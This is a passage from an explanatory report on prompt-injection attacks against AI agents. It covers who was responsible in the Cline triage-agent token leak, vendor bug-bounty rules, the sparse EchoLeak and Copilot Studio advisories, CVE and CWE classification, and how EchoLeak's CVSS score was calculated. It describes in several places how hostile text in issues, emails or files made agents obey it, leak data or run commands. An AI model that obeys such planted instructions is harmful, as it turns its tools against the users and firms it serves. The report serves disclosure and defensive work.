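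Khan then told Bargury which test accounts were Khan's own and denied controlling the one that had planted the issue. In a note quoted by the AI Incident Database, Khan also denied conducting "overt testing on Cline's repository" and said the tests had taken place on a copy. Raptor reversed its conclusion and rated the denial as high-confidence evidence. A denial alone is weak evidence, since a guilty person would probably make one too. Stronger evidence is that Khan passed the anonymous email to Cline a week before the release. This would have made little sense for anyone planning to use the token, because a proper check by Cline would have made the token worthless.

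Copying would explain the resemblance that misled Raptor. From 2 January, anyone could read the test issues in Khan's public test copy. The unidentified account first appeared 24 days later and planted a title that closely followed Khan's wording. Bargury thinks its owner probably found the copy by watching Khan's activity on GitHub. If so, the wording is evidence of what the attacker had read, and an investigator who treated it as a personal style would wrongly suspect Khan.

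Khan's blog post further increased the number of possible suspects by making the full method public on 9 February. The planted issue was already 12 days old, so the post did not inspire it. Snyk's summary describes an unknown actor exploiting the flaw eight days after the disclosure, which can wrongly suggest that the post came first. By then Cline had removed the triage agent. Cline also cut off the nightly build's shared files on 9 February, and that build ran only once a day. If the token leaked through this route, it almost certainly did so before Khan published the post. The post may have prompted someone who already held the token to use it, but there is no public evidence either way.

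Much of the disclosure timeline also depends on one source. When Bargury asked Raptor for its evidence that Cline had ignored the report, Raptor answered that it had only Khan's account. Cline's later replies support that account. In them, Cline accepted that Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and called the response time "unacceptable". Khan published those replies too, but Cline could easily have disputed them if they were false.

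### Who is answerable for the agent having obeyed

The AI Incident Database lists Anthropic among the developers of the AI system and Cline as both a deployer and one of the parties harmed. These labels describe roles, not fault. GitHub (the code host) and the unknown attacker also belong in any division of responsibility.

The attacker has the clearest responsibility for the release. Cline, Anthropic and GitHub may have been careless, but only the attacker decided to put software on other people's machines without their consent. Cline's users had not agreed to take part in a demonstration, though one could argue for leniency because OpenClaw is not malware and the release exposed a real weakness. Blaming the attacker alone would not fix that weakness, and the next attacker could use it.

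The case against Anthropic rests on its model, Claude, and the component it made to connect Claude to GitHub. In Khan's tests, Claude obeyed the hostile title on every attempt. The component let a deployer open the agent to every GitHub user while allowing it to run commands, a combination Anthropic could have blocked. In Anthropic's defence, Cline chose both settings, and no developer can yet guarantee that a model will ignore every injection. One LWN reader blamed the software that turns a model's unreliable output into sensitive actions, rather than the model itself, but Anthropic wrote part of that software, so the argument only partly helps its case.

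GitHub shares responsibility because its build system let a job with few privileges leave stored files for a job that held publishing tokens. Khan adds that GitHub made tampering much easier in November 2025 when it changed how it clears old files. GitHub can reply that nobody has to use shared files in a release build. Cline's production build did not use them, which suggests that its nightly build could have done without them too.

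The strongest case is against Cline, because it controlled the most points at which the attack could have failed. Snyk says Cline's two settings for the triage agent made the agent dangerous, even though Snyk discloses a partnership with Cline. Cline could also have used separate credentials for test versions and checked that it had revoked the right token. In *Clinejection*, Willison (2026) faults the company for not handling Khan's report promptly.

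As precautions, Cline restricted the triage agent's access to GitHub, gave it no publishing token, and required a maintainer's approval for production releases. The route from the agent to the token ran through a GitHub feature that Khan calls "often misunderstood", so a careful team could have missed it in December. Cline had much less excuse after 1 January, when Khan sent it a description of the problem. It then had 27 days to switch off the triage agent before anyone planted the issue, and switching it off eventually took about half an hour.

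## Reporting to the vendor and reading its advisory

The usual way to tell a vendor about a flaw is coordinated disclosure, in which the reporter describes it privately and neither side publishes until the vendor has fixed it. Khan tried this with Cline and got no useful answer for more than five weeks. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have review teams, written rules and cash rewards, so a reporter is more likely to hear back from them. The public may still get only a one-sentence description of the flaw, as it did with EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

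### Who should receive the report

The mail assistant in the car-park example might combine a product, a model and a mail service from three different companies. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 7 April 2026, has a rule for one such combination: "Vulnerabilities in OpenAI model should be reported directly to OpenAI."

That rule is hard to apply to an injection. The model followed the instructions in the email, but the product put the email in the context and allowed the file to be sent out, and an outsider usually can't tell which of these the vendor will treat as the flaw. It's probably best to report first to the company whose product carried out the unwanted action, because that company can block the action whatever the model outputs. If the same text also works on another company's product that uses the same model, the report should also go to the model's provider.

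Telling several companies about a flaw can cost the reporter a bounty. Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, whose terms date from 20 November 2026, a flaw in third-party software earns a reward only if it affects a Microsoft service, the reporter has not told the software's vendor, and no other bounty programme covers it. Microsoft promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it cannot promise this for other companies. It passes a report's technical content to an affected company only after telling the reporter and getting the company's written commitment not to take legal action against them. A reporter who cares most about a quick fix may do better to write to every affected company at once and give up the reward.

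Agents that customers build are a separate case. Microsoft said its bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot excluded any "user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation". If a firm built its own assistant and let it send any file without asking, the report should go to the firm.

### What the report should contain

Microsoft asks for the product and version (or the web address of an online service), any special configuration, step-by-step instructions, a working demonstration and an explanation of the impact. For Copilot it also asks for the conversation ID, which the user can get by typing a short command in the chat. The ID should help Microsoft find its own record of the session. In its Microsoft 365 Copilot rules, Microsoft also asked how the reporter expected the system to behave, which in a hijacking means what the user had asked it to do.

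An agent's behaviour depends on more than its version number. Pustozerova and colleagues list other details that a full description may need, including the agent's permissions, memory state, tools and skills with their versions, and messages exchanged with other agents. If the report leaves out a saved memory that the attack depends on, the instructions may work only on the reporter's account.

Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish reproducing an incident from gathering forensic evidence about it. Bounty programmes are designed for reproduction, which a researcher can do with a test account and invented files. A firm whose assistant has forwarded its payroll list needs the vendor to preserve the records of that session. The firm should ask for this explicitly and give the time, the account and the conversation ID, because the vendor can reproduce and fix the flaw without keeping those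 records.

The report can also put its recipient at risk. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that incident reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting system itself. A report about an injection contains text that hijacks agents, so it could hijack the vendor's own agent if the vendor uses one to sort incoming reports, as Cline did. Reporters can reduce this risk by putting the injected text in a separate, clearly labelled file.

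### What Microsoft, Google and OpenAI accept

All three companies accept reports of injections through third-party content, but they want the reports to show an effect on a victim. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rates an injection as Critical if it can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the victim clicking anything, and as Important if the victim has to click. An injection that only lets an attacker "influence or manipulate the generated output" gets no severity rating, which Microsoft's Copilot bounties require.

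That can leave out serious cases. Suppose an email makes the mail assistant write in its summary that a supplier has changed its bank details. The assistant has stolen nothing and taken no privileged action, so the flaw would apparently get no rating. But the employee might pay a large invoice into the attacker's account.

Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes a bug bounty programme for AI products that the company started in 2025. Google's examples of qualifying flaws include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and an injection that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. SecurityWeek lists rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in Google's main products, and up to $15,000 for theft of sensitive data.

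OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, announced in March 2026, covers attacker text that can "reliably hijack a victim's agent", and requires the behaviour to be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". Covered products include the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives a maximum reward of $7,500, for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that include clear recommendations for fixing them. OpenAI has a separate programme for conventional security flaws and may move reports between the two, so submitting to the wrong programme should do little harm.

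| Company | Rules | Impact it pays for | What does not qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Copilot bounty, revised 7 April 2026 | Theft of another user's data, or privileged actions on that user's behalf | Injections that affect only the attacker; attempts to extract the system prompt |
| Google | AI reward programme, launched in 2025 | Changes to a victim's account or data, or theft of sensitive data | Under the 2023 rules, known flaws and harm already possible with other tools |
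| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty, announced in March 2026 | Harmful actions by a victim's agent, or leaks of the user's sensitive data | Injections that work less than half the time |

The entry for Google's exclusions comes from Google (2023), which predates the current programme. Microsoft has a similar but vaguer exclusion for "categories for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". Vendors are still looking for general defences against injection, so Microsoft could apply this exclusion to many reports, and reporters can't know in advance whether it will apply to theirs.

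Someone who reported a flaw like EchoLeak today might also earn less than in early 2026. Microsoft's dedicated bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot ran only from 17 February to 18 March and was open only to participants in a live hacking event. It offered up to $8,000 for a critical flaw that disclosed information. The continuing Copilot bounty covers the consumer versions, so a new flaw in the business version would probably fall under Microsoft's standard award of $5,000 for a complete report of a critical flaw.

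### Showing an effect that does not occur every time

Vendors are used to flaws that reproduce consistently, but Pan (2026) notes in *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* that a finding about an AI feature may fail to reproduce on the second attempt. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and successes, the settings, and the results of a control run without the hostile text.

Suppose a reporter's attack works in 10 of 20 attempts. This appears to meet OpenAI's threshold, but if the true rate is exactly 50%, a reviewer who makes another 20 attempts has a 41% chance of seeing fewer than 10 successes. With 15 successes, the reporter could be fairly confident that the true rate is above 50%, because an attack with a true rate of exactly 50% has only about a 2% chance of succeeding 15 or more times in 20 attempts.

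The threshold excludes less reliable attacks that criminals would still find worthwhile. The argument for it is that reviewers have limited time, and a less reliable attack takes more attempts to confirm, both initially and when they retest it after the fix. The number of reports is also growing quickly. Pan cites the bounty platform HackerOne, which recorded a 540% rise in prompt injection findings in 2025.

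Microsoft's Copilot rules require the flaw to be reproducible on "the latest, fully patched version" but set no minimum reproduction rate. When the product runs on Microsoft's servers, that version can change without notice. If the reporter records the date and time of every attempt, Microsoft can check whether an update explains why its own attempts failed.

### Confidentiality and deadlines

Microsoft requires reporters to keep a flaw confidential until the company has fixed it, and to withhold detailed attack code for another 30 days. A reporter who sets a deadline for the fix loses the bounty. Microsoft typically takes two weeks to review a report. Anyone who disagrees with its decision has 30 days to ask for a second review, after which the decision is final.

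A deadline is one of the few ways a reporter can put pressure on a slow vendor. Cline, for example, removed its triage agent only after Khan published. But a rigid deadline can expose customers if the fix is difficult. Microsoft's terms do not prohibit publication that follows its disclosure policy, and researchers can opt out of the bounty programme, but they may have to choose between the bounty and control over when they publish.

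### What the EchoLeak advisory disclosed

According to Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April and published it on 11 June. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, describes the vulnerability in one sentence: "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot" allows an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network.

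Microsoft's own advisory adds little. In the copy at exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft wrote that it had "fully mitigated" the flaw, that users had nothing to do, and that it was publishing the notice for transparency. Two fields read "Exploited: No" and "Publicly Disclosed: No". Neither the record nor the advisory covers:

- how the hostile text reached Copilot, which was by email
- how the data got out
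- when the flaw first appeared and when Microsoft fixed it
- how many customers it exposed
- what customers could look for in their own mailboxes and logs

The public learned the first two from Aim Labs and the press. The CVE record links to Aim Labs' page on EchoLeak, but the CVE programme, not Microsoft, added that link.

Microsoft did not say how many customers the flaw affected. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that it was now closed. If this is true, no customer lost data to an attacker. But outsiders cannot check this or work out how long customers were at risk. About five months passed between the report and the advisory, and the flaw may have existed well before January. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Microsoft's fix would stop a different email that used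 the same weakness.

The advisory was correct that customers did not need to do anything to get the fix, but this did not help anyone who wanted to investigate. Copilot audit records last 180 days on the standard plan. On 11 June, a customer could have searched them back to 13 December 2024, covering the whole period since Aim Labs' report. By the end of July, all the January records had expired. If the advisory had included a recommendation to export logs, customers could have preserved that evidence with little effort.

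Security Point Break (2026), writing in May about eight other flaws in Microsoft's cloud services, argues that customers should act on an advisory even after the vendor has fixed the flaw, though ignoring it might seem reasonable. Microsoft has fixed the platform, but customers still control their own settings and how much data the next flaw could reach. In the mail example, a firm could respond to such an advisory by restricting which files the assistant can open.

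### Copilot Studio in 2026

On 22 January 2026, Microsoft disclosed a comparable flaw, CVE-2026-21520, in Copilot Studio, the service customers use to build their own agents. Capsule Security, a security company, found that text submitted through public forms could make agents leak company data.

| | EchoLeak | Copilot Studio flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier reserved | 9 April 2025 | 30 December 2025 |
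| Record published | 11 June 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| AI or injection in the description | Yes | No |
| Affected versions or dates | None | None |
| Microsoft's statement on exploitation | "Exploited: No" | "Not Exploited" |

MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is less informative than EchoLeak's description. It describes only an exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorised person, and the one hint of an injection is its weakness category, command injection. A security team that searched its list of new flaws for "AI" or "prompt" would find no match in the description, where the only sign of AI is the name Copilot Studio.

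Microsoft published this record 23 days after reserving the identifier, compared with 63 days for EchoLeak. A vendor can reserve an identifier long after it receives a report, so the shorter gap does not show that Microsoft fixed this flaw faster. Other 2026 advisories suggest that the format has not changed much. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-42824* repeat word for word the EchoLeak advisory's explanation of why customers don't need to do anything.

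Short advisories also make it easier for others to misreport what happened. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's data on the flaw, lists it as "Not Exploited" and credits Capsule Security. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor, classifies the same case as an incident because the flaws "were exploited in practice". The entry names no attacker or victim, so it probably misreports Capsule Security's demonstration as an attack. If Microsoft had written that only researchers were known to have used the flaw, readers could have resolved the discrepancy quickly.

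### Why vendors publish so little

Until 2024, cloud providers generally disclosed a flaw only if customers had to act. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains the reasoning, which was that customers with no update to install needed no information to stay secure. In that post, Microsoft promised to publish critical cloud flaws even when customers have nothing to do, and it published both Copilot cases as a result. The promise does not cover less severe flaws or specify how much detail Microsoft will publish.

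Vendors also worry about copycats. A 2022 Data Center Knowledge headline gives Microsoft's argument as "We Don't Want to Zero-Day Our Customers", meaning that the company does not want to publish an attack that customers cannot yet stop. This is a good reason for caution with software that customers update themselves, since some take months to do so. It is a much weaker reason once a vendor has fixed a flaw on its own servers, because every customer gets the fix without doing anything.

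Copycats could still try the method on other companies' products, and Willison had already seen related attacks on a dozen products before EchoLeak. But a brief advisory does little to prevent this if researchers publish the details anyway, as Aim Labs did. In its terms, Microsoft asks researchers to withhold attack details for 30 days after a fix. It could publish a fuller advisory when that period ends.

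The third reason is privacy. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) describes a policy of notifying potentially affected customers directly and keeping those notices as targeted as possible. This protects a customer that would not want competitors to know about a leak. But if Microsoft fails to identify a victim, that customer hears nothing and might wrongly conclude that it was unaffected. Privacy doesn't prevent Microsoft from publishing the dates of exposure or how it searched its logs, since neither identifies anyone.

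Critics have wanted fuller disclosure for years. In June 2022 Amit Yoran, then head of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of silently fixing a flaw in its Azure Synapse service and playing down the risk. Bob Huber, Tenable's chief security officer, told TechTarget that transparency mattered more than finding the right naming system for cloud flaws. Tenable has a commercial interest in fuller disclosure because it sells products that help companies find vulnerabilities. Its customers also need the information, though, because a server-side fix prevents future leaks but does nothing about a file that has already leaked.

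### Reading "no evidence of exploitation"

A vendor can truthfully write that it has no evidence of exploitation whether it searched every relevant log, a few of them, or none. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* quotes Microsoft's warning that manipulation of AI systems can leave "little or no obvious trace" and go unnoticed without proper logging.

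A vendor's statement that it found no attack is more reassuring if its search was likely to find one. Suppose a flaw was open for 150 days, and there is a 20% chance that someone used it once, on a random day. The vendor then reports that it found nothing.

| What the vendor searched | Chance of finding the attack if it happened | Chance that it happened, given that the vendor found nothing |
|---|---|---|
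| Nothing | 0% | 20% |
| 30 days of logs, with a method that recognises half of attacks | 10% | 18% |
| All 150 days, with the same method | 50% | 11% |
| All 150 days, with a method that recognises 90% of attacks | 90% | 2% |

In the second row, the probability that an attack happened and the vendor missed it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that no attack happened is 0.8. The chance of an attack is therefore 0.18 ÷ 0.98, or about 18%, so the search has hardly changed the estimate from 20%. In the last row, the same announcement is strong evidence that no attack happened.

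The date of the statement also matters. exploitDog's copy of the EchoLeak advisory, from about eight months after publication, still reads "Publicly Disclosed: No", although Aim Labs' findings had been public since June. Either the field describes the situation on the day of publication or nobody has updated it, so the "Exploited: No" beside it may also be out of date.

If a news article and three databases all repeat the vendor's statement, a reader still has only one source. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded "Exploitation: none" for EchoLeak three days after Microsoft's advisory, and for the Copilot Studio flaw two days after that flaw's record appeared. CISA probably did not search Microsoft's logs in that time, so its entries are unlikely to be independent evidence.

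A vendor could make the statement meaningful by adding two or three sentences that name the logs it searched, the first and last day covered, and what it looked for. It could also report whether the search found the researchers' test sessions. Aim Labs and Capsule Security both attacked real Microsoft services, so a search that missed their tests would probably miss an attacker who used the same method.

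A vendor may be unable to check whether anyone exploited a flaw because it has deleted the prompts or agreed not to read customers' messages. It can then say that it does not know, and tell customers what to look for in their own records. For EchoLeak, that would have meant telling customers, while the audit records still existed, what kind of email to look for and which dates to check.

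## Deciding whether a hijacking flaw gets a CVE ID

A CVE ID is a public name for one flaw in a product, so that researchers, vendors and customers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. It does not name an attack or a victim. If attackers had used EchoLeak against a hundred companies, it would still have one ID. An attack that combined three separate flaws could involve three IDs.

An ID also doesn't indicate a flaw's priority. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said at an online forum in July 2026 that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first (forum notes, CVE Program, 2026). An ID is still useful because security teams use IDs to search for flaws and assign work, and they can easily overlook a flaw without one.

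### The tests in the rules

CNAs, the organisations that may assign CVE IDs, follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules separate what a CNA must, should and may do. Most of the tests for a vulnerability are in the "should" group, so two CNAs can reach different decisions about similar flaws without either breaking a mandatory rule.

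The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that flaws in machine learning, unlike those in ordinary software, have to meet statistical thresholds. But the rules set no minimum success rate, so a CNA could assign an ID to an injection that works once in 20 attempts, even though OpenAI's bounty programme would reject it.

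| Question | Rule | What it means for a hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a security impact? | 4.1.2 | Leaking a file counts; writing a rude summary does not |
| Do the default settings cause the problem? | 4.1.3 | Insecure defaults usually count; a well-documented risk that the user chose to take does not |
| Did the attacker only get past a filter? | 4.1.6 | Evading an injection detector is usually not enough |
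| Is the product publicly available? | 4.2.10 | An assistant that a firm built only for its own staff normally gets no ID |
| Does the flaw involve AI or the cloud? | 4.2.3 | Neither can be the sole reason to assign or refuse an ID |
| Will anyone disclose the flaw? | 4.2.5 | A CNA cannot assign an ID to a flaw that it expects to stay secret |

The rule on public availability excludes many agents. If the firm in the car-park example had built its own mail assistant, a flaw in it would probably never get an ID, however many files the assistant leaked. If the assistant relied on a public framework, a flaw in that framework could get one.

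### Three invented cases

Suppose a developer downloads a coding agent and asks it to explain a project. A hidden instruction in one of the project's files makes the agent run a command that sends the developer's passwords to a stranger. The security impact is clear, so the decision depends mainly on the agent's approval settings. If the agent runs commands without approval by default, a CNA should usually treat that as a vulnerability, although it may decide otherwise if the default is well documented and widely known. If the developer turned approvals off despite a clear warning, the CNA should not assign an ID. The case for an ID is strongest if approvals were on and the injection bypassed them.

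The number of IDs is harder to settle. Suppose five companies' agents use the same model, and all five obey the file. Under rule 4.2.14, each vulnerable product gets its own ID if there is a secure way to use the model, but they all share one if there is not. A CNA that can't tell should assign separate IDs. Separate IDs are probably the better choice, because each company has to release its own fix and customers need to know which products have one. David C's doubt that any measure will ever eliminate injection seems to favour a single ID, but a developer can still limit what the agent does when the model obeys, for example by blocking commands that send data out.

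Suppose a customer gets past the content filter on a shop's chatbot and persuades it to write an insulting poem about the shop. Nobody has gained access to anything, so this is not a vulnerability under rule 4.1.2. Rule 4.1.6 supports the same conclusion, because content filters are inherently imperfect. It could be a vulnerability if the filter had a specific programming fault, such as skipping every message longer than a certain length, and getting past it exposed customers' orders.

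The same distinction applies to hijackings. An injection detector's failure to catch a hostile email normally doesn't get a CVE ID, but if the assistant then forwards a confidential file, the weakness that allowed the forwarding may still qualify for one.

Suppose a company discovers that a stranger's calendar invitation can make its online assistant reveal a customer's documents, and it fixes the flaw on its own servers without telling anyone. The company can't refuse to assign a CVE ID just because the assistant runs in the cloud. However, the flaw can't get an ID while the company intends to keep it secret and nobody else is expected to disclose it.

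CNAs should disclose a flaw and assign an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. The second condition matters for hosted products because customers may have work to do even when they have nothing to install. For example, Microsoft declined to assign an ID to the 2025 gap in Copilot's audit log, but customers needed to reassess any investigation that relied on the old logs. That is a good argument for an ID if the gap counts as a vulnerability.

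If the company assigns an ID to a flaw that affects only hosted products, the record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", as EchoLeak's does. The tag means that customers probably have no software to update, but it doesn't indicate whether they should check their logs.

### When the vendor says no

The CNA whose scope best fits the flaw gets the first chance to assign an ID. This is often the vendor, which makes sense because the vendor knows the product, but it also lets a company judge a flaw that could embarrass it. The rules partly compensate for this because other CNAs should agree when a vendor says a vulnerability exists, but they don't have to defer to a denial in the same way.

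A reporter's options depend on whether the flaw is already public:

- **Public flaws.** If the vendor refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) must decide whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, the Root has up to 72 hours from learning of the refusal to get another CNA to assign the ID.
- **Private flaws that the vendor denies.** The reporter must use the programme's dispute process.
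- **Private flaws that the vendor accepts but won't number.** The reporter can ask a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that no other CNA covers, to assign an ID and publish the record. A reporter that is itself a CNA with a suitable scope can assign the ID directly.

Publishing puts more pressure on a vendor than a private request does because it starts a 72-hour deadline. It can also cost the reporter a bounty and, if the flaw is still open, help attackers. The 2026 rules added a requirement that a CNA offer a way to request an ID without accepting terms that prevent the assignment or publication of a record. A CNA that doesn't offer this loses its right to decide first.

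The deadline may be hard to meet. At the July forum, Daniel Larson of the US cybersecurity agency CISA described growing queues at the CNAs of last resort, which often depend on overloaded vendors to confirm a finding.

Anyone can dispute a decision or the content of a record, though CNAs should try to settle the disagreement informally first. A CNA that marks a published record as disputed must explain why in the record. Some disputes never end, and at the CVE Board (2025) meeting on 1 October, some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions, while others preferred records that present both sides. Hijacking flaws seem likely to produce such disputes, since a vendor can say that an agent following instructions is working normally. If a CNA can't decide whether to assign an ID after a reasonable effort, it should assign one so that people have a name for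 the problem.

### Unfinished guidance on AI

The CVE programme has been working on more specific advice since 2024. The security company Zafran says the CVE AI Working Group formed in August of that year. By 8 January 2025, the group was drafting a document on when AI flaws should get IDs, according to that day's CVE Board (2025) minutes.

In October 2025 the group presented the Board with a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products. It covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications, not in the models. The Board wanted clearer distinctions between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit. It had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

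No final version seems to be public. The 2026 rules mention AI only in a ban on basing a decision solely on the type of technology. The July 2026 forum focused on using AI to find flaws in other software, and its participants did not agree on how far the programme should change. A CNA that receives a report of a hijacking flaw therefore still has to apply general rules and its own judgment.

### Whether a model can have a CVE ID

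NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* presents the fullest case against assigning CVE IDs to models. It argues that a model is a file of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it. NVIDIA sorts most proposed model CVEs into three groups. The first is flaws in the surrounding software, where NVIDIA says the IDs should be assigned to that software. The second is tampering with weights or training data, which it treats as a supply chain security issue. The third is statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or giving wrong answers to adversarial inputs, which it does not consider a vulnerability.

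For any proposed ID, NVIDIA then asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an ID to help users find and fix it. It answers no to both in almost all cases. Its one possible exception is a model deliberately poisoned during training, because the altered weights are a distinct file that users can identify and replace.

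The main comparison is with SQL injection, in which the database works as designed and the application is at fault for passing on an attacker's query. This helps explain why a mail assistant's developer should limit what the assistant can send. The comparison is less useful for explaining the fix, because models have no equivalent of parameterised queries, so even a careful developer may be left with some risk.

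Zafran objects that a lack of identifiers for AI problems slows the progress from discovery to fix. This is a reasonable concern about flaws without IDs, but it does not show that the ID should belong to the model, since an ID for the application could serve the same purpose.

Amazon's record for CVE-2026-136267 is a better test of NVIDIA's position. Amazon published it on 25 November 2026 for Kiro Web, its hosted development tool, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces it on its page *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. An attacker could run commands in a customer's environment through content that the agent repeated back to the user, but Amazon tied the flaw to agents running particular models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

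Amazon assigned the CVE ID to the application, as NVIDIA recommends, and fixed the problem there. But the attack also depended on the choice of model, so developers of other tools that use those models might want to test for it. The record lists Kiro Web as the only affected product and names the models only in the description. A good compromise would be to keep the ID with the application and name the models in a field that software can search.

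The answer to NVIDIA's second question could also differ if one version of a model were much easier to hijack than the version before it. With an ID, users would know which version to avoid. Ordinary injections affect every model to some degree, so an ID for each model would give users little to act on.

### Anthropic as a numbering authority

*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the CVE programme designated Anthropic as a CNA on 28 July 2026. A CNA's approved scope determines which flaws it may assign IDs to. If Anthropic's scope includes its own products, a researcher who wants an ID for a flaw in Claude Code would have to ask Anthropic first, and the rules on refusals and disputes would apply to Anthropic's answer.

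AI companies also find flaws in other companies' software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which such companies can assign CVE IDs to the flaws they find. It names no participants, so Anthropic's designation does not by itself mean it is taking part. The companies must provide reproducible evidence and have people validate it. They cannot assign an ID if the product's vendor is a CNA. Otherwise, they must contact the vendor and wait 72 hours in case another CNA assigns the ID.

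These limits would stop an AI company from using its CVE numbering authority to publish a record against a competitor that runs its own CNA. They also mean that the competitor decides first whether a hijacking of its agent reveals a vulnerability.

### CWE-1427 and the problem of counting

Each CVE record must give the type or cause of the flaw, normally as a category from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The category closest to prompt injection is CWE-1427, which describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that the model cannot tell apart from the developer's instructions.

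This seems to fit the mail assistant, but according to a note in the entry, CNAs should check that the root cause is a failure to neutralise input while building the prompt. If the product used third-party sources that it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", a different category might be needed. A CNA that follows the note could therefore leave many hijacking flaws out of the category that a researcher would search first.

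In early December 2026, CIRCL listed only 32 records under CWE-1427, and not all of them concern hijackings:

- In the monitoring product REMS, a logged-in user could type an injection into a chat and reveal the system prompt. No third-party content was involved.
- A record from IBM concerns the way its IBM i operating system calls a library. It has no apparent connection with language models, so the category is probably a mistake.
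- A GitLab flaw, shown in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, allowed an attacker to extract a private issue through prompt injection. This is much closer to a hijacking.

CWE-1427 also misses the best-known case, EchoLeak. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE (2025), listed it under CWE-77, command injection, in an entry last modified that August. GCVE's current copy of the CVE record lists CWE-74, a still broader category for injection of any kind. The record for Amazon's Kiro Web avoids this problem by listing both CWE-1427 and a category for operating system commands.

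*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined flaws in which a language model is part of the vulnerable chain of execution. Four older categories of injection and code execution accounted for 65.9% of them, but the study concludes that CWE categories cannot fully capture the model's role. For instance, if a model turns an email into a harmful database query, "SQL injection" describes the last step but leaves out the email and the model.

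Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to avoid relying on the categories by having AI agents classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. In this actor-critic system, one part proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system sorted the records into three groups, then matched the adversarial ones to a list of attack types from NIST, the US standards institute.

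| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |

Most AI-related records therefore concerned ordinary software flaws, which is consistent with the working group's view that problems mainly arise around models. Disclosures of adversarial flaws increased from 2024 onward. The adversarial group includes more than prompt injection, so 670 is not an estimate of the number of hijacking flaws.

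Even small classification errors could distort the result. If the system had wrongly labelled 0.5% of the 126,000 unrelated records as adversarial, it would have produced about 630 false entries, almost as many as the whole group. It could also have missed flaws whose records contain too little detail. Maugeri recommends adding full advisories and related references in future work, but this would not have helped much with Microsoft's Copilot Studio flaw, whose official description does not refer to AI.

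None of these counts measures how many agents have been hijacked, because a flaw with a thousand victims adds only one record and the hijacking of an in-house assistant may add none.

### How EchoLeak scored 9.3

Many CVE records include a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The CNA chooses values for several properties, and a fixed formula converts those values into the score. GCVE's copy of the EchoLeak record contains the values Microsoft chose, written in a short code called a vector. The table gives the standard CVSS 3.1 weights for these values.

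| Property | Microsoft's choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Over a network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |
| Scope | Changed | Selects the formula |

"Scope" means whether an attack can affect anything beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. The calculation below uses the changed-scope formulas in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*.

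Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.717

Score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) ≈ 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

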